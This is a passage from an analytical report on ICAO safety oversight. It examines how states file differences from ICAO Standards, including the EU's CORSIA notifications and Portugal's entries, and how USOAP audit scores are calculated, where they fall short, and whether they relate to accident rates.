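These deviations were central to safety, since licensing Standards exist to keep unfit or unpractised pilots out of the cockpit. But states declared and explained them, they were temporary, and other states could refuse to accept them. That makes them honest flexibility, and probably the best use states have made of Article 38. States filed partly because the incentives had changed. Normally a state that files a weaker rule gets nothing in return and may attract unwelcome attention. In 2020, filing was the practical way to keep a country's crews flying abroad, so governments had more to lose by not filing.

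The register lists only what states chose to enter, so it does not show how many relaxed their checks without declaring it. The relaxations also continued past their first deadline. ICAO had planned to keep the special section open until 31 March 2021, but then replaced it with a system of "Targeted Exemptions" through which states could extend the relaxations. The new system at least made states apply again under new terms, which is better than letting old entries continue.

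ICAO handled another pandemic problem differently. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2020) concerns, among other things, amendments to Annex 6 that would defer an upcoming requirement for cockpit voice recorders to store 25 hours of sound. The delay affected the whole industry, so changing the date in the Standard made more sense than having many states file the same difference.

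### The EU and the carbon scheme

The Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA) is a harder case. Under it, airlines pay for emission cuts elsewhere to offset growth in the sector's emissions above a baseline. ICAO's Council adopted the scheme in June 2018 as a new volume of Annex 16. The EU did not want to give up its existing emissions trading system, under which airlines must surrender an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit on flights within Europe.

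ICAO's *Adoption of the First Edition of Annex 16, Volume IV* (2018), the letter that announced CORSIA on 20 July, asked states to notify differences before 1 December. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2018) set out a vague common reply. Member states were to tell ICAO that "certain differences" existed on both monitoring and offsetting, that four months was too short to change EU law, and that they did not need to go into offsetting yet because those rules would apply only later. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2020/954* (2020), the member states sent their notices. An airline that read one would not have learned how EU law differed from CORSIA on any particular provision.

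A precise filing took seven more years. The second edition of the Standards became applicable on 1 January 2024. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2025/2090* (2025), dated 10 October 2025, gave member states two months to enter the differences in EFOD. The EU explained that it had waited until its own legislation was complete, and the 2018 notices remained valid in the meantime. Almost two years is still a long delay under a treaty that requires immediate notice.

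The main difference concerns which flights count. For a given year, CORSIA calculates an airline's obligation as

OR = OE × SGF

where OR is the amount it must offset, OE its emissions on the international flights covered, and SGF a growth factor for the whole sector. The EU leaves flights within the European Economic Area, and between that area and Switzerland or the United Kingdom, out of OE. Suppose an airline emits 1,000,000 tonnes on international flights, 600,000 of them inside this zone, and the growth factor is 0.1. Under ICAO's Standard it would have to offset 100,000 tonnes. Under the EU's rules it offsets 40,000, and for its European flights it surrenders allowances instead.

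The EU told its members to label this a category A difference, meaning the European rule is stricter. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) sets out the case for that label. In 2022, flights within the European Economic Area emitted 49.1 million tonnes, and airlines received free allowances for 23.1 million. They had to pay for the other 26 million tonnes, just over half. The Commission's modelling put the CORSIA obligation for flights under the EU system at only 5 million tonnes in 2024. The years differ and the CORSIA figure is modelled, but the gap is wide, and it grows from 2026, when the free allowances end. The claim to be stricter is well founded on environmental grounds.

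It fits ICAO's definitions less well. Category B is for a rule that differs "in principle, type, or system", and replacing an offsetting scheme with a trading system seems a clear example. Category C is arguable too, because the EU does not apply ICAO's offsetting rule on these routes at all. The Commission wrote in its draft that the flights "are not subject to offsetting requirements". The final text omits that sentence. Member states instead notify ICAO that airlines ensure compliance by surrendering EU allowances, and that they regard these airlines as "compliant with CORSIA offsetting requirements". The practice is the same in both versions, but the final wording presents a substitution as compliance.

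The filing also became shorter between the draft and the final decision. In the draft, the Commission went through EU law point by point and identified about a dozen departures that, in its view, triggered the duty to notify. They included an earlier reporting deadline, a rule that only verifiers accredited in the European Economic Area may check an airline's emissions report, and a different procedure for exempting small operators. The final decision prescribes four differences, and none of these three is among them. There may be a good reason for this, since the decision leaves states free to file more on their own, and the notices from 2018 may cover some of the rest in general terms. But the common filing is not a full account of the differences that the EU's own lawyers found.

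The EU acknowledged one weakness in its rules, which exempt some flights that CORSIA covers, such as research flights and subsidised services on routes that governments consider a public necessity. It told its member states to report this difference under category C.

The EU has left ICAO's scheme, CORSIA, for a large group of flights, but it declared the exit and replaced the scheme with a more demanding one. Judged by whether it hollows out the standard, the exit does little harm to the climate, although it weakens the aim of a single global scheme. The greater risk is that a government with a weak national carbon scheme will copy the form of the filing, exempting its airlines from CORSIA and labelling the difference "more exacting". The Commission published figures to support its label, but Article 38 does not require them, and no one at ICAO is responsible for rejecting an unsupported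 label.

### Long lists and empty ones

The EU's filing also shows why the number of differences is a poor measure of a state's safety. Each of 27 governments filed the same four differences, which makes more than a hundred entries in EFOD, all from one body of law. Ranking countries by their number of differences would mark down every EU state for a carbon policy that is mostly stricter than ICAO's.

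Portugal's list is candid. Alongside the sailplanes, Portugal states that it cannot yet provide evidence that its aeronautical data meet ICAO's quality levels. It also warns that it cannot guarantee the confidentiality of accident investigation records, because its courts may order their disclosure. These admissions to other governments are unflattering, and Portugal could only have made them after checking its own practice against the Standards. Other entries are trivial, such as one marked "more exacting" that concerns the legal definition of the candela, a unit of light.

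But a list can also go out of date. Under Annex 8, Portugal reports that European design rules do not require the protection against explosive and incendiary devices that ICAO wants in large aircraft, and adds that work under way should lead to a change by the end of 2009. That remark was still there in late October 2025. A foreign reader can't tell whether regulators never made the change or made it and nobody updated the entry. Nothing in the system makes Portugal return to the entry once its target date has passed.

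The empty parts of the list are harder still to interpret. Portugal has "NIL" against 20 of the 29 volumes and parts of ICAO's Annexes. Some of these entries probably mean full compliance. Others may mean that Portugal has differences it does not consider significant, since the handbook needs to include only significant ones. For instance, the part of Annex 6 that the flight-bag amendment changed has a "NIL", although the Commission had concluded in 2021 that the amendment created a difference. The EU may have changed its law to match since then, or Portugal may have judged the difference too minor to include. CORSIA also has a "NIL". The EU had just told Portugal to file two significant differences from it, but the two-month period had not yet ended.

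Portugal evidently checks its rules, yet its blank entries could still mean several things. In a country with no procedure for finding differences, a blank may mean only that nobody looked. Oman's Civil Aviation Authority warns its staff that a "nil" notification can mislead others just as an incorrect one can, and that this could affect the recognition of licences, inspections of Omani aircraft abroad and ultimately traffic rights.

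EFOD can reduce this ambiguity because it has states declare compliance as well as differences for each provision. An auditor can check a declaration of compliance by asking to see the regulation and inspection records behind it, but has no claim to check when a state leaves the entry blank.

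## How audit scores are made, and what they show

ICAO's auditors ask a government to prove its answers to their standard questions, so they don't have to rely on the differences a state has filed and can examine one that has filed none. The resulting effective implementation score has become the usual way to compare countries' safety oversight, but it is less exact than it looks.

### From the memorandum to the corrective plan

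A state consents to audits by signing a memorandum of understanding, which follows a standard text in ICAO's *Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Manual* (2011, since revised). The state promises to open its offices, files and restricted areas to the auditors, appoint a coordinator, and keep its compliance checklists up to date. ICAO cannot audit a government that refuses to sign, but it reports the refusal to its Council and to all other members. ICAO gives at least 120 days' notice of a visit, and in the last 90 days the state can change the date only for a compelling reason.

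The auditors examine the eight critical elements, and ICAO's answers to frequently asked questions divide these into two groups. The first five cover what a state has to establish: an aviation law, operating regulations, an authority with staff and money, qualified technical personnel, and guidance and tools for inspectors. The last three cover what the state then has to do: license and certify people and companies, monitor them afterwards, and make sure that the safety problems it finds get resolved. Auditors look for these elements in eight areas: legislation, the organisation of the authority, personnel licensing, aircraft operations, airworthiness, accident investigation, air navigation services and aerodromes.

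The 2020 edition of the audit, which ICAO used from 2022 to 2024, has 790 protocol questions. Each belongs to one element and one area. For example, a question about how an authority trains the inspectors who check airlines would count towards the fourth element in the area of aircraft operations.

Before the visit, the state answers the questions itself and uploads supporting documents. On site, the team interviews officials and reads records. It may also visit airlines or airports, accompanied by the authority's staff. If the team sees a problem at an airline, it records a finding against the state, because the state was responsible for catching it.

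The state also has to supply the evidence. According to the manual, "absence of evidence will normally be reflected as a finding". A state that stays silent therefore loses marks in an audit, whereas under Article 38 it is taken to comply.

Each finding now concerns one question. The state has 45 days to propose a corrective action plan, which names the office responsible and a date for each step. ICAO restores the mark only after verifying evidence that the state has fixed the problem. Staff at headquarters can check the text of a missing law or procedure once the state has written it, but if the problem concerned practice, ICAO sends a validation mission, which looks only at earlier findings.

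### Does a filed difference spare a state a finding?

Article 38 lets a state depart from a Standard once it has given notice, but ICAO's published grounds for an audit finding make no exception for differences that a state has filed. ICAO's report for 2022–2024 lists three grounds: the state's oversight system does not comply with the Chicago Convention; the state has not implemented ICAO's Standards, Recommended Practices or procedures; or it has not applied ICAO's guidance and the accepted practices of the industry. The 2011 manual has much the same list.

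ICAO's *Evolution of the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) Continuous Monitoring Approach* (2025), a paper the Council prepared for the 2025 Assembly, contains draft rules that treat a state's EFOD filings as monitoring data. Under these rules, ICAO does not validate the data but uses them to decide which states to audit and what to examine. The data "do not affect the EI [effective implementation] score or a PQ [protocol question] determination".

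Filing a difference therefore does not by itself change a state's score. A particular question could still be worded to allow for a filed difference, and an auditor is unlikely to object to a rule that is stricter than ICAO's. But a state with a weaker rule will probably lose the mark, whether or not it has filed a difference. It can also lose marks for neglecting Recommended Practices and guidance that it had no duty to follow. The score measures how closely a state follows everything ICAO has asked for, not whether it has broken the law.

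A state cannot protect its score by hiding a weak rule if the auditors ask about it, but declaring the rule first does not raise the score either. ICAO has one tool that could encourage disclosure, the mandatory information request. Under the manual, it can send one to a state whose compliance checklist is out of date or contradicts other evidence, and a state that fails to answer properly can receive a finding. But ICAO counted only four such requests in 2022–2024, when fewer than half of states used EFOD.

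### One percentage from hundreds of answers

ICAO calculates the score as

EI (%) = (satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions) × 100

If 700 questions apply to a state and it answers 560 of them satisfactorily, its score is 560 ÷ 700, or 80%. If ICAO then accepts that 50 of the 140 failed questions do not apply, the score becomes 560 ÷ 650, or 86.2%. The state's oversight has not changed, but its score has risen by about as much as the world average did between 2014 and 2024. Excluding such questions is sensible, since a country that builds no aircraft should not be marked down for having nobody to supervise aircraft design. But anyone comparing two states' scores needs to know how many questions applied to each.

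Every question counts the same, so a state can make up for weak enforcement with good laws. If 400 of the 700 questions concerned what a state has established and 300 concerned what it does, a state that met all of the first group and none of the second would still score about 57%.

| | Established (of 400) | In practice (of 300) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| State X | 380 (95%) | 180 (60%) | 80% |
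| State Y | 320 (80%) | 240 (80%) | 80% |

Passengers would have good reason to prefer state Y. These numbers are invented, but the pattern in state X is common. In western and central Africa, the average score in 2024 was 82.6% for primary legislation and 35.7% for resolving safety issues.

ICAO now shows two further scores on each state's profile, both calculated with the same formula from a smaller set of questions. The "implementation" score covers only the last three elements, and would be 60% for X and 80% for Y. The "priority" score covers questions with a significant effect on operational safety. ICAO wants states with a low priority score to act urgently, because a low score can indicate a higher risk of a significant safety concern. These two scores provide much of the information missing from the overall percentage, although each still gives equal weight to the minor and major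 questions in its set.

In 2011 ICAO calculated a state's overall figure as the average of the eight elements, so each element counted equally however many questions it contained. It also published the percentage a state lacked, rather than the percentage it had achieved. Under the present formula, the weight of enforcement depends on how many questions ICAO asks about it. This is one reason it matters that the experts who reviewed the programme, in ICAO's *Recommendations Made by the Group of Experts for a Universal Safety Oversight*, called for a set of questions that is "focused, balanced, and comprehensive".

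### The record from 2014 to 2024

Between 2014 and 2024 the average score of 159 states rose from 62.47% to 68.67%. ICAO also gives the averages for each element:

| Critical element | 2014 (%) | 2024 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Primary aviation legislation | 73.9 | 78.3 | +4.4 |
| 2. Specific operating regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 | +9.1 |
| 3. State system and functions | 60.8 | 72.6 | +11.8 |
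| 4. Qualified technical personnel | 48.5 | 63.2 | +14.7 |
| 5. Technical guidance, tools and safety-critical information | 63.8 | 71.7 | +7.9 |
| 6. Licensing, certification and approval | 69.4 | 74.0 | +4.6 |
| 7. Surveillance | 58.6 | 63.1 | +4.5 |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | 55.1 | 57.1 | +2.0 |

The first five elements gained 9.6 points on average, and the last three gained 3.7. States got better at writing regulations, setting up authorities and training staff. They made much less progress in monitoring airlines and airports, and hardly any in making sure the problems they find are fixed.

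A simple explanation for the lag in enforcement is that a government can adopt a regulation or a training programme once and then show it to the auditors, whereas surveillance needs inspectors and money every year. Resolving safety issues may also mean grounding an airline that the government owns or depends on. A more generous explanation is that states have to build the system before they can run it, so enforcement will catch up. That is plausible for a country that passed its first modern aviation law in 2020, but less convincing for the world as a whole, because ICAO had been auditing states for 15 years by 2014.

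Even the largest gain, in qualified personnel, needs careful reading. That element covers whether a state has set minimum qualifications for its technical staff, trains them, and keeps records of the training. The third element covers whether the state has enough staff.

The world average for the eighth element, resolving safety issues, barely changed, partly because weak regions improved while stronger ones declined. Eastern and southern Africa rose from 24.0% to 37.6%, and western and central Africa from 28.5% to 35.7%. These scores are still very low, but they are real gains in the hardest part of the system. Over the same decade, North America, Central America and the Caribbean fell from 64.0% to 56.6%, and South America fell by about a point.

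Airworthiness had the highest average score of any audit area in 2024, at 82.5%. Accident investigation had the lowest, at 56.1%, up only 2.6 points in ten years. ICAO explains that many states still lack adequate laws, staff and money for investigations, and that the audits began covering this area only in 2005.

Part of the problem may lie with ICAO. *Internal Audit Report on the Aviation Safety Audit Process* (Jackson, 2021), a review of the programme for ICAO's Office of Internal Oversight, found only nine qualified auditors for accident investigation. Just 40% of validation missions in the previous five years had covered accident investigation, so some improvements may have gone unrecorded. One state complained that its progress would not count because no expert was available to check it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because audits covered air navigation services even less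 often, and their average still rose by 9.5 points.

### What happened when auditors came back

Repeat audits are a better test than averages, because they compare a state with itself. ICAO reports 89 cases in the ten years to 2024. The score rose in 50 of them, by an average of 20.76 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.34. Across all 89, the average change was a gain of 4.94 points. ICAO takes this as evidence that the programme improves oversight.

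The evidence for that is modest. Nearly 44% of repeat audits ended in a lower score, and there is no comparison group of states that ICAO left alone. ICAO also selects states for audit partly on risk, including low earlier scores. Some states that score unusually badly through bad luck will do better in the next audit whatever ICAO does.

The size of the individual changes is more informative than their average. In 47 of the 89 cases, the score rose or fell by at least 15 points. A state that scored 75% on one audit could easily score 60% or 90% on the next. Some of this movement reflects real change in the state, and some may come from new questions or from auditors who judge the same evidence differently. In either case, an old score gives a foreign government or an insurer a poor guide to what an auditor would find today.

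In December 2023 the Canadian Press reported that a draft ICAO audit gave Canada a "C" for flight safety and oversight, down from an "A+", a steep fall since 2005. JDA Solutions' *Canada’s bad USOAP score= message to other Civil Aviation Authorities?* reprints the report. ICAO scores in percentages, so the letters are presumably the journalists' shorthand. If the draft was right, Canada's score fell even though the country doesn't lack lawyers or inspectors, and anyone who had relied on its earlier result was badly out of date.

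### Why the average tends to rise

A state's score can hardly fall between full audits. As Jackson points out, a validation mission rechecks only the questions that a state has failed, so the score either improves or stays the same. Answers that were satisfactory years ago still count, even if the inspectors have since left. From 2016 to 2020 ICAO carried out 211 activities, of which 50 were audits and 161 were validations of various kinds, so about three quarters of its checks could raise a state's score but not lower it.

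Selection has the same effect. ICAO considers a state for a validation mission once it has completed 75% of its corrective plans in an area, so these missions mostly update the scores of states that have been making progress. The world average also leaves out 34 states, and would probably be lower if ICAO could include them. By the end of 2024, ICAO had never audited six of them, including Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen.

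Scores can also understate a state's progress, because a question stays marked "not satisfactory" until ICAO confirms that the problem has been fixed. By June 2021 states had 36,407 open corrective plans and considered 11,097 of them complete, but ICAO had not yet confirmed this. If half of those claims were true, thousands of questions were still marked "not satisfactory" after the state had fixed the problem. Regional offices told Jackson that some governments were frustrated to have done the work and seen no change in their score.

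The questions also change. ICAO recalculates every state's overall score after each revision of the list, so the 2014 and 2024 averages are based on different sets of questions. Dropping a hard question raises the scores of states that failed it, and adding one about a new requirement lowers the scores of states that are not ready for it. All this makes the overall gain of 6.2 points hard to interpret. The gap between the first five elements and the last three is better evidence, because most of these distortions affect both groups. The gap is also what one would expect if governments have to satisfy an auditor on a limited budget.

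In 2025, the latest year with figures, ICAO identified 2,862 findings and closed 985, according to the programme's newsletter, *Insight* (2026). The ratio of closed to new findings depends heavily on how many audits and validations ICAO carried out that year, because a full audit produces many findings at once, while states take years to close them. The annual figures alone therefore do not show a sharp deterioration.

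### Old results and too few auditors

In the 2021 internal audit, Jackson judged the programme's procedures well designed and gave it the second-best of four ratings, "Some Improvement Needed". That rating doesn't show that the score measures oversight well, because the review covered how ICAO ran the audits and expressly excluded the method itself, and the review's comments on the score were critical.

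The main concern was the age of the scores. For 23% of states, the last activity of any kind had taken place between five and ten years earlier, and for another 11%, more than ten years earlier. Jackson wrote that this called the accuracy and reliability of those states' scores into question. The problem predated the pandemic, though it got worse when ICAO stopped all on-site work in March 2020. In the four years before the pandemic, ICAO carried out 45 on-site audits, about 11 a year. At that rate, it would need 17 years to audit each of its members once.

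Many of those audits also covered only some subjects. Over the five years to 2020, only 46% of audits included aerodromes and 52% included air navigation services, mainly because ICAO had too few experts, or too few who spoke the right language. An overall score may therefore combine a recent answer about pilot licensing with a much older one about runways, and the percentage does not show how old each answer is.

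ICAO was also struggling to keep up with the paperwork from its audits. It had never assessed 17% of the open corrective plans. States had changed another 15,110 after ICAO assessed them, so those assessments might no longer apply.

A shortage of money explains much of this. In 2017–2019 the regular budget covered 65% of the programme's non-staff costs, and the rest came from savings and commercial income that ICAO could not count on. The regular budget paid nothing towards maintaining the online systems, including EFOD. The position had not improved much by 2025. ICAO had 114 auditors on its roster, down from 116 in 2021, and warned that retirements and a budget with no nominal growth threatened the programme. The programme still depended on experts lent by member states.

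Jackson was also concerned about independence. ICAO's regional offices have targets for raising the scores of the states in their region. Staff from these offices may help a government correct a problem and then take part in the mission that checks the correction. In two of the three validation missions that Jackson sampled, a team member came from the state's own region. ICAO has safeguards: the team leader comes from elsewhere, headquarters makes the final decision on each question, and since April 2021 a written policy has required auditors to disclose conflicts of interest. These safeguards should prevent crude favouritism, but headquarters still works mostly from evidence that the team collected.

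### Postponing the exam, and preparing for it

A state that expects a worse result has a reason to delay its audit. Jackson warned that growing attention to scores, with targets and comparisons between countries, could make governments reluctant to accept an audit. Validation missions carry no risk of a worse result, so states accept them more readily.

States postponed ten activities in 2022–2024, when ICAO carried out almost a hundred. In 2025 they postponed seven, and ICAO completed 20. The proportion rose markedly, although the numbers are small and some states will have had good reasons, such as an election or a natural disaster. A postponed slot usually goes unused, because other governments need months to prepare and the auditors assigned to one country may have the wrong skills or languages for another.

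States know the audit questions in advance, and ICAO encourages them to study, which has both benefits and drawbacks. In a regional working paper, ICAO (2020) advised states to read each question together with the guidance given to auditors and any earlier finding, after which "it should be clear what the auditor is seeking". The advice concerned air navigation services, where the region's average score was below 60% for qualified staff, surveillance and resolving safety issues.

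Publishing the audit questions is fairer than keeping them secret, and it gives authorities a checklist of what they need to function. A government that works through all the questions honestly will find gaps it did not know about, including many that it should have filed as differences. But an authority can also learn from the questions which documents to produce. It can write an inspection manual and fill in a year's surveillance plan before ICAO's auditors visit, then let both lapse after they leave. Auditors can counter this by asking for records that go back several years, but if they find only recent ones, they have to judge whether the system is new or was staged for the audit.

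### How ICAO has responded

ICAO's management accepted all of Jackson's recommendations. It has carried out one of the most useful by adding the implementation and priority scores, so that foreign governments can see when a state's respectable overall score comes mainly from good legislation. It also agreed to record the reasons for cancellations and flag those that states could not justify.

ICAO has been slower to deal with old results. Jackson wanted a maximum interval between audits, and management promised a process for setting their frequency by June 2022. In July 2026 Serkan Simitcioglu, the new head of monitoring and oversight, told the programme's newsletter that there was "a clear need to explore" time limits for audit results, but that ICAO had made no formal decision. A time limit would be awkward for ICAO as well as for states. If results expired after, say, seven years, ICAO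 would have to either audit far more often or admit that it had no valid score for many members.

Another reform addresses the gap between documents and practice. On 1 August 2026 ICAO began to apply new questions on safety management systems, the procedures that airlines, airports and other companies use to look for and deal with hazards in their own operations. Auditors ask whether the state properly approves and supervises these systems. ICAO trained more than 110 auditors, using case studies to help them tell "the formal existence of processes" from their real use. If the training works, states should find it harder to pass with freshly written manuals. The reform will also make new scores harder to compare with old ones, and auditors must still mark each answer as either satisfactory or not.

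ICAO also set up a study group in 2026, with experts from 13 states and three regional bodies. It will examine whether audits can focus more on outcomes, whether small states need a different approach, and whether the deadlines for corrective plans should change. The group plans to meet between September 2026 and May 2027. It can only make recommendations to ICAO's Secretariat and Council, so any limit on the age of a score is unlikely to apply before the second half of 2027.

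## Whether better-scored states have fewer accidents

ICAO's *Indicator Catalogue* lists the effective implementation score as a "predictive or leading" indicator, one that should give warning before accidents happen. The catalogue's rationale is that compliance with international standards is the key to safe aviation. If so, states with better scores should have fewer accidents.

A link between high scores and fewer accidents would not prove that audits make flying safer, since wealth may explain both. Three claims need separate evidence: that high scores go with fewer accidents, that audits raise scores, and that audits reduce accidents. The mixed results of repeat audits give modest support to the second claim, but testing the other two requires accident data.

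### Scores and accident rates

In 2007 ICAO gave its Assembly the results from the first 53 states to go through a new, broader audit. William Voss, then president of the Flight Safety Foundation, attended as an observer and described the results in AeroSafety World's *President's Message* (2007). About half of the states had too few inspectors to supervise their airlines, and 68% had no formal programme for checking that airlines followed the rules. ICAO had also compared regions' accident rates with their failings in oversight, including licensing, surveillance and the resolution of safety problems, and Voss called the relationship "extraordinarily strong".

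The 53 states were only 28% of ICAO's membership, and a comparison of regions has few data points. Regions also differ in wealth, terrain, weather and aircraft. Even a perfect correlation between regions would not show whether the low-scoring states within each region are the ones whose airlines crash.

ICAO's *State of Global Aviation Safety* (2011) repeats that scores correlate with accident rates, citing a 2010 safety conference, but gives no coefficient. It also plots each state's score against its air traffic and finds that busier states tend to score higher. Busier states probably also have larger airlines and better-equipped airports, which could instead explain the correlation with accident rates.

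Few published studies compare states statistically. In *International standardization compliance in aviation*, Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015) used negative binomial regression, which suits counts such as deaths, where most states have none in a given year and a few have hundreds. They found a relationship between compliance with ICAO's standards and fatalities, and found that national income (GDP) and population were also associated with fatality rates. The paper grew out of Spence's 2013 master's thesis, *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation*, which found that fatality rates fell as compliance rose. This relationship was statistically significant regardless of a state's wealth or the size of its commercial aviation.

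This is the best evidence that wealth alone doesn't explain the association. But the thesis and the paper come from one project, so they count as one finding. The effect could also be small, because statistical significance means only that chance is an unlikely explanation. Wealth is also a crude control, since two countries with the same income can differ in the age of their fleets, the mountains around their airports, and how well their governments work. A competent government will probably have both a good aviation authority and good air traffic control, so its score would partly reflect that general competence.

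Other evidence suggests that wealth doesn't fully explain differences in accident risk. In *Moving Up*, Barnett (2013) estimated the chance that a passenger who picked a flight at random would die on it. For 2000–2007, the chance was about 1 in 2 million on airlines from "advancing" countries, which include Singapore, South Korea, Brazil and India. That was seven times the risk on airlines from fully developed countries. Some of the advancing countries already had rich-world incomes or life expectancy, yet their safety record was almost identical to that of the newly industrialised ones.

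In 2008–2012 the advancing countries cut their risk to 1 in 6.6 million. The least developed countries' risk rose from 1 in 800,000 to 1 in 600,000, a change small enough to be due to chance. By the end of 2010 ICAO had audited 177 of its 190 members, evidently including countries in both groups, but only one group became visibly safer. Barnett was not testing the audits, and the advancing countries may also have bought better aircraft or trained their pilots better. Still, the pattern suggests that an audit is not enough by itself. If audits helped, they probably helped governments that had the money and staff to act on them.

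A state can also raise its overall score a good deal while barely changing the activities that seem most closely linked to accidents. The regional correlation that Voss described rested largely on licensing, surveillance and resolving safety problems, and as a group these parts of the score have improved least.

### ICAO's projection of fatal accidents

To mark 25 years of audits, ICAO compared the actual number of fatal accidents in each year from 1975 to 2024 with a projection:

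projected fatal accidents = lowest fatal accident rate of 1975–1999 × that year's traffic

Suppose the lowest rate was one fatal accident per million flights (an invented figure). The projection for a year with 38 million flights would then be 38 fatal accidents. Because traffic has grown, the projection climbs after 1999, while the actual number has fallen. The gap between the two lines is supposed to represent the accidents the world avoided.

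Using the lowest rate instead of the average makes the projection more cautious, but it still assumes that without new measures the rate would have stopped improving in 1999, when the audits began. Flying had already been getting safer for decades. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* (2024) gives estimates by Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the risk of death each time a passenger boards a plane. It was 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977, 1 in 750,000 in the next decade and 1 in 1.3 million in 1988–1997. The risk fell by a factor of about 1.9 per decade before any audits. The table compares what happened next with two alternatives, one in which the risk stays constant, as in ICAO's projection, and one in which the earlier trend continues.

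| Period | Actual risk per boarding | Risk frozen at 1988–1997 level | Earlier trend continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 1 in 1.3 million | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 1 in 1.3 million | 1 in 4.8 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 1 in 1.3 million | 1 in 7.9 million |

Deaths per boarding fell by a factor of about 10.5 between 1988–1997 and 2018–2022. If the earlier trend had continued, they would have fallen by a factor of about six, which leaves a factor of 1.7 to explain. This calculation is rough because it relies on three early data points, and ICAO counted fatal accidents rather than deaths per boarding. Still, it suggests that most of the gap in ICAO's chart would have appeared under the earlier trend.

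ICAO could reply that safety was not guaranteed to keep improving at the old pace. Barnett told MIT News that it is very hard to keep improving at the same rate after decades of sharp gains. Perhaps the easy improvements had run out by 1999, and staying on the trend took something new, such as audits. But many other things were new as well. Barnett points to collision avoidance systems, extensive training, and the work of bodies such as the American aviation regulator and accident investigators. ICAO itself credits the audits together with growing concern about safety, other oversight measures and better technology. We can't divide the credit among them using the chart, because it has one line for the whole world and no group of unaudited states for comparison.

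The timing offers little evidence that audits reduced accidents. In the table, the first decade with audits almost exactly follows the old trend, and the faster progress came later. ICAO's own figures for that period were also disappointing. The global accident rate was 4.2 per million departures in 2005 and, according to ICAO (2012), 4.2 again in 2011, by which time it had audited 95% of its members. *Why the Change?* (Donoghue 2010) quotes Nancy Graham, then head of ICAO's air navigation bureau, telling the 2010 safety conference that fatal accidents and deaths had fallen over ten years, but that ICAO had been less successful in its aim of significantly reducing the accident rate. ICAO described the rates as "low but unfortunately stable".

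Audits may take years to reduce accidents, since a state has to hire and train inspectors before they can find problems. The accident rate eventually fell, to 2.2 per million in 2025. But that figure covers only aeroplanes above 5,700 kg, whereas ICAO's older series started at 2,250 kg, so the two rates are not strictly comparable.

### Why accident counts settle so little

In July 2026 ICAO released its accident figures for 2025 with its latest Safety Report:

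| Scheduled commercial flights | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 95 | 85 |
| Accidents per million departures | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Fatal accidents | 10 | 4 |
| Fatal accidents per million departures | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Deaths | 296 | 387 |
| Deaths per billion passengers | 65 | 78 |

Fatal accidents per flight fell by about 60% from 2024 to 2025, but deaths per passenger rose by 20%. One crash killed 260 people, and the other three fatal accidents killed 127 in total. The average audit score hardly moved, at 69%. The accident figures had swung even more the year before. Wilder (2025), in *ICAO Flags Safety Risks as Traffic Sets Record*, reports that accidents rose from 66 in 2023 to 95 in 2024, and deaths from 72 to 296. The world's aviation authorities are very unlikely to have become that much worse in twelve months.

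Counting fatal accidents avoids giving one large aircraft so much weight, but there are very few of them. If the underlying risk had been the same in both years, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as ten and four about 18% of the time. So even the most encouraging figure for 2025 is weak evidence that flying became safer that year.

For a single state the problem is much worse. At the 2024 rate, a country whose airlines make 100,000 flights a year would have one fatal accident about every 37 years. It would have a 76% chance of a decade without one, and a country with twice the risk would have a 58% chance, so a clean decade hardly distinguishes the two. In 2025 there were four fatal accidents, so the airlines of nearly all of ICAO's 193 members had none, whatever their governments scored. Researchers can pool many years to get more accidents, but then they have to match those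 accidents to scores that may be a decade old.

It isn't obvious which country's score to use for an accident, because an airline from one country may crash in a second country, under the guidance of that country's controllers, in an aircraft that a third country certified. For broad groups of countries, the choice may matter less than expected. Barnett found nearly identical results when he assigned accidents to the country where they happened instead of the airline's home country. In a study of individual states, though, moving one crash from one state to another could greatly change both states' records.

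The result also depends on which accidents a study counts. In 2010 Asia had the lowest accident rate of any region in ICAO's figures, at 3.1 per million departures, just below North America's 3.3. But nine of Asia's 24 accidents were fatal, while none of North America's 35 were. Asia would therefore rank first in a study of all accidents but well behind North America in a study of fatal ones. One possible reason is that some countries record minor accidents more thoroughly than others. If so, good oversight could make a state's accident rate look worse.

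Counting near misses, which are far more common than accidents, runs into the same difficulty. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a paper on combining accident records from different countries, cites interviews in which pilots working in Greece said that fear of blame and damage to their careers discourages reporting. A low incident count may therefore reflect either safe flying or underreporting. The paper also cites an ICAO finding that only 57% of 269 commercial accidents in 2018–2023 had a published final report. Researchers have no official account of the other 115 or so to examine for failures of oversight. The gap exists partly because some states lack the capacity to investigate, so there is least evidence about the states where oversight is likely to be weakest.

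### What this means for audits as a cause

Accident investigations offer some evidence of how poor oversight could contribute to crashes. The 2017 safety report of the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, listed deficient or missing state oversight among the most common contributing factors over five years, according to AeroSafety World. This makes a causal link more plausible, since an inspector who never visits an airline can't notice that it skips maintenance. But deficient oversight is also common where there have been no accidents. Because 68% of the first 53 states lacked a formal surveillance programme, it would appear in many accident files even if it had caused none of the accidents. A proper test would compare the oversight of airlines that had crashes with that of similar airlines that had none.

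The data support a link between weak oversight and more deaths, and suggest that wealth does not explain all of it. They don't establish that ICAO's audits caused the worldwide fall in fatal accidents, or that the audits failed, since accident counts could easily miss a useful effect. If audits prevented one fatal accident in ten, they would have prevented about two in 2010, when there were 19, and about one in 2024. Normal variation from year to year would hide a difference that small.

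## What happened when audit results had consequences

Fatal accidents are too rare to show how a bad audit result affects safety, but its effect on governments is easier to see. A ministry that has ignored its auditors for years may find money for inspectors once a bad result puts its airlines' routes at risk. ICAO made no such threat for half a century, but the United States introduced one in 1992. ICAO's audits gained some of the same force more slowly, as governments agreed to share the results with each other and then with the public.

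### From confidential audits to a public warning

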